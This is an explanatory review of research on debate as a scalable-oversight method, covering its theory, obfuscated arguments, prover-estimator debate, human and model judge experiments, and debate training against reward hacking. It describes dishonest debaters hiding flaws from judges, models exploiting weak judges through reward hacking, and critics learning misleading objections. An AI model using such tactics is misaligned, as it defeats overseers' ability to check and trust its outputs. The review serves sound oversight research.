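The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, training should teach debaters that honesty wins. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about both places, because each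 debater has a reason to bring up facts that defeat the other's last point.

An analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, somewhat supports this hope. A judge with limited computing time can check a short proof that someone else has found, and problems with such proofs form the class NP. If two debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

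For example, suppose Alice claims to have counted the prime numbers below one million. She must also state her count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

*AI safety via debate* also reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit, which it had to name in advance. With six pixels, the judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of images, while it recognised only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one digit, the honest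 program won 74.4% of the time. The programs could choose which pixels to show but not fake them, so the result depends on evidence that the judge can trust. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is not useful if the coin stays hidden.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

The prime-counting debate works because Bob knows which half contains the error. After experiments with human debaters on physics questions, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often prevent the honest one from knowing where the error is. In what they call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step, and the argument is too long to check by sampling. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking ten at random finds it only 1% of the time.

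Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Fast tests prove that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one would be able to factor the number. To a judge, a long, correct argument can look much like this dishonest one, since a dishonest opponent can always insist that it contains a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate, but as far as they could tell, less obvious arguments of this kind existed for every physics question they studied.

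The honest debater in this position knows the answer but is uninformed about which step is wrong, and the rules make it choose a step anyway. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that it can express its uncertainty instead:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how probable it finds each subclaim.
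3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in the same way, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses points if it named the wrong one. Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible values of RSA-2048's smaller factor into ten ranges and claims of each one that it doesn't contain the factor. The estimator has no information about where the factor is, so it gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picked a range at random and said that 90% was too low, and a person could then check the range, the prover would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points the tenth time, so it would gain nothing on average. To gain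 points on average, it would need information about the factor that the estimator lacks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can prevent a dishonest prover from benefiting on average in this way, using computation comparable to the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step is enough to leave the conclusion completely open.

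The protocol rejects correct but fragile arguments because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The estimator's computation grows at least eightfold with every subclaim added to a split, so each split must have few subclaims. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The theorem applies to debaters that have reached the game's equilibrium. It does not establish whether training would bring language models to that equilibrium, or how many important questions have stable arguments.

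### Where uninformed parties enter a debate

Opposed rewards remove much of the pressure to agree that affects cooperative groups, since a debater gains nothing by giving in. Many experiments also assign each debater a side that it must keep, so debaters can't conform to each other. Irving and colleagues' original rules instead let both debaters defend the same answer, so that neither has to lie. An uninformed party can still be a debater, the judge or a member of a judging panel.

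A debater without evidence has as much reason to speak as one with evidence, because its reward depends only on the verdict. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) show in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that if messages carry no penalty and debaters care only about winning, the game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which their statements have no connection with the truth. A rational judge would ignore such statements and be exactly as accurate as without the debate. This is the worst case, so useful debates are still possible, but rivalry alone can't guarantee informative arguments.

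When debaters are assigned sides, it also matters which of them has the evidence. Suppose the audit report settled the choice between the suppliers, but only one debater had read it. Half the time, that debater would be on the right side and would quote the report. The other half, it would not mention the report, and its opponent would have nothing to quote. A judge who always believed the report, and guessed when neither debater quoted it, would be right 75% of the time, compared with 100% if both debaters had the report. A judge who knew which debater had read the report could also do better, by treating that debater's silence about it as a sign that it was on the wrong side.

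The judge is less informed than the debaters by design, so the main danger is that it will mistake confident statements for evidence. Using a panel of judges also brings back the problem of conformity if the judges talk to one another, and the problem of correlated error whether or not they talk.

### Early experiments with hidden texts

Several early experiments gave the debaters a story that the judge couldn't read in full. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about such stories. In its own experiment, human debaters did help the judges. The debaters could quote the story, the judges could ask questions, and each debate continued until the judge ended it.

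Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and again hid the text from the judge. Debate helped weaker judges, both people and models, and helped more when the debaters were stronger. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added tasks such as mathematics and coding in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) again used hidden texts and found that judges became more accurate after debaters had trained against copies of themselves.

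These results suggest that some of debate's early success came from showing the judge passages that were hidden from it. If the judge can already see all the material, the debaters have to help it reason.

### What a critic adds when nothing is hidden

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this harder case with programming problems and with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer argues without a critic.

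The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often, when the judge reached a correct verdict, it worked through the problem itself instead of only summarising what the others had written.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
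|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

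In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about equally good, so it was uninformed in the sense of having no useful ability to add. The judges in those two pairings gained nothing from the critic but lost no measurable accuracy, although they did much less checking once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. Both conditions for success, a better critic and a judge that checks, were missing in the same two pairings, so these experiments can't show which matters more.

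The successful critics mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the programming tests, replacing the critic with a second independent proposer did not have the same effect, so the benefit did not come simply from more computation. Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they read the whole debate or only the opening statements.

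### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges on factual claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic air travel and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the 507 human participants began with a false belief about the general topic, which let the researchers see whether debate corrected mistakes or spread them.

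| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. With consultancy, in which one model argued for an assigned answer and the judge asked questions, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. People's improvement with debate is encouraging, but they started at 41.3%, so random guessing would also have raised their accuracy, and they finished only moderately above the 50% expected from guessing.

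Most of the models probably knew the relevant facts from training, so they had less to gain from debate. Carro and colleagues therefore also prompted models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. With these prompts, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but left Claude Sonnet 4's average at about 51%. Claude judges with a true belief improved from 91.4% to 93.4%, while those with a false one fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The prompts asked models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some judges may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognise good arguments.

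### Judges who vote and judges who discuss

Some participants in this study discussed the debate in groups of two to four, with a coordinator to keep the conversation going. Individually, 52.0% of them were right before reading the debate, 63.0% after reading it and 62.2% after the discussion, so all of the improvement came from reading the debate. The researchers also combined individual verdicts into group votes, which were right 62.5% of the time with equal weights and 65.3% when weighted by confidence. These figures reuse the same participants' answers, so they are weak evidence that voting beats discussion, but they give no reason to spend time on a discussion.

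The results with model judges are a stronger warning. Panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges read each debate. On each panel, two judges held one belief and the third held the opposite.

| How the panel decided | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% |
| Equal vote | 53.8% |
| Discussion, then individual verdicts | 50.0% |
| Discussion until all agreed | 44.0% |

Forced consensus was significantly worse than every other method. Even panels with a true-belief majority did worse after discussion, falling from 92.6% to 81.9%. When the judges had to agree, those in the minority changed their verdict 53.8% of the time and those in the majority 5.1%.

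Without that requirement, judges in the minority gave up a right verdict in 25.8% of cases and a wrong one in 17.7%. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different invented personalities, so the choice of models may not fully explain the improvement. Increasing the size of a panel from three to seven did not reliably help under any method.

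Having model judges vote independently prevents conformity, but the judges can still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimated that ten model judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

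In about half of the mistakes that all nine judges in Kohli's panel shared, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none. A debater trained against such a panel could learn to exploit a weakness like this and win every vote at once. *JuryProbe* (2026) offers a partial remedy by identifying when judges are likely to miss the same false claims and further checking a panel's risky acceptances against sources.

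### Replacing the contest with cooperation

If competition encourages misleading arguments, debaters might do better by working together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement and could change their answers. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows average accuracy.

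| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average. However, debate's accuracy was 49.2%, about what a judge would score by choosing between the two answers at random, so beating it is a small achievement. Accepting the answer of whichever model had done better would have been slightly more accurate than either method.

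The judges also had little to decide, because under disagreement resolution the two models nearly always ended up agreeing, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore mostly measures how well two models deliberate, and they run the same risk of agreeing on a mistake as any cooperative group. The test also excluded questions that both models initially got wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models argue honestly, which is what oversight is meant to check. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution had an advantage of 6.3 points with the weakest judges but a disadvantage of about 3 points with the stronger ones.

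In the October 2025 study that described the babbling equilibrium, Chen and colleagues also found that competition was harmful. Pairs of models had to decide whether a GPT-4 response contained a mistake. The models tended to miss different errors, so a judge that always sided with whichever model was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone. But in four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model on a measure that mainly rewards finding errors. Debaters misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. When the models sought consensus instead, they repeated each other, and strong models gave up correct judgements to agree with weak ones.

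A third protocol told debaters to add missing evidence and accept each other's valid points, while a program checked their quotations. Of the three protocols, only this one beat the better single model on average. One of the debaters also acted as the judge in these tests, so they provide little evidence about debate with a separate, weaker judge. The theoretical ranking of the protocols compares the worst equilibrium of competition with the best equilibrium of cooperation, so it is less informative than it looks.

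### Training debaters against a weak judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most of these experiments only prompted existing models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the rewards come from the verdicts of another model, the judge. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of improving at the task.

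A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions got worse. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer and raised that peak from 72.6% to 74.7%. Debate thus closed 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached when the rewards came from the true answers. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because on questions without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

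Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew much longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions improved but the critic still learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

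When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model exploited it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. Elasky and colleagues found that replies did not help, but they measured single verdicts with untrained debaters. Replies may help once training has taught the critic to attack correct solutions as well as incorrect ones.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the judge could see and whether it could check the arguments.

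| Study | What the judge could use | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Quotations from a text it couldn't read | Judges improved, especially with stronger debaters |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), tasks with nothing hidden | The whole problem | No consistent gain over the judge alone |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programs and puzzles it could work through | Gains in three of five pairings |
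| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Mathematics it could partly solve | Less reward hacking in training |
| Carro and colleagues | Its own knowledge and the debaters' claims | People improved, models varied |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert questions far beyond its ability | About equal to a coin toss |
| Chen and colleagues | The whole task, but the judge was also a debater | Usually much worse than the better model alone |

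The most likely explanation is that debate helps when it gives the judge new information that the judge can check. A counterexample to a program does this if the judge can trace how the program handles it, but a technical argument about graduate-level chemistry doesn't if the judge can't follow either side. This would also explain why people learned from debates about unfamiliar facts while models that already knew those facts gained less.

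Whether the critic can choose its side may also matter. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree, so its disagreement was evidence against the solution. An opponent with an assigned side always disagrees, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects. Both explanations still need a direct test, because these comparisons are between different studies.

### Setting up a debate

Before running debates, a designer should use questions with known answers to measure how well the critic and the judge each recognise wrong answers on their own. If the critic is no better than the judge, a debate is unlikely to help. Elasky and colleagues' results support this test, but they cover only five pairings.

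A program should compare every quotation with the source and show the judge which ones match. Researchers have tested verified quotations only together with other features, in the human debates of 2023 and in Chen and colleagues' cooperative protocol, so their separate effect is inferred. Checking for exact matches stops debaters from inventing passages, but it doesn't show that a passage supports the claim or that the document is genuine. Both debaters should have all the sources, so that the one defending the correct answer can quote the decisive source. This recommendation follows from the calculation with the audit report and is also untested.

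Collecting independent verdicts before any discussion is the design choice with the most direct support. Carro and colleagues found that discussion did not help people and that forced consensus made identical models less accurate. Each judge should record a verdict and a confidence score before seeing anyone else's, and the vote should use those records. Asking one model eight times, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces random variation but leaves the model's biases in place. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method, because the best method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a few do.

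Judges could be given the option to return no verdict, though the evidence for this is indirect. When Carro and colleagues kept only human verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. They applied this filter after the judges had decided, and judges who know they may decline could behave differently. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater that admits ignorance, but only if it can defend the claim that the question can't be settled. Otherwise, debaters could win on any question by claiming that nobody can know the answer.

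A stricter rule would reject any claim that has not passed enough checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove error limits for such a rule when a person questions a single model. Suppose each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, and a true claim passes each check 98% of the time because the person sometimes makes a mistake. If the person requires five passes, a false claim gets through at most about 3% of the time and a true one about 90% of the time. With ten, the figures are about 0.1% and 82%. Requiring more passes therefore rejects more false claims but also more true ones. The guarantee holds only if each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, and a debater's free-form argument provides no such minimum.

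A designer could run the same debates twice with the same judge, once with the relevant documents and once, as a control, with irrelevant documents of similar length. The questions should be new or invented, so that the debaters can't know the answers from training. This proposal is an inference from the other findings, and none of these studies tested it.

Suppose the judge picks the better supplier 55% of the time alone, 60% after the control debate and 80% after the debate with the audit report. The audit report then accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points gained. About 80 questions in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that 20-point difference. If the two debates give similar results, the judge is not using the evidence. If the judge is less accurate after the control debate than alone, the debaters can mislead it without any evidence.

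The control also tests the judge's confidence. A judge should be much less confident after hearing two uninformed debaters. If it is just as confident, its confidence reflects how well the debaters argue, and the designer should not use it to decide when to withhold a verdict.
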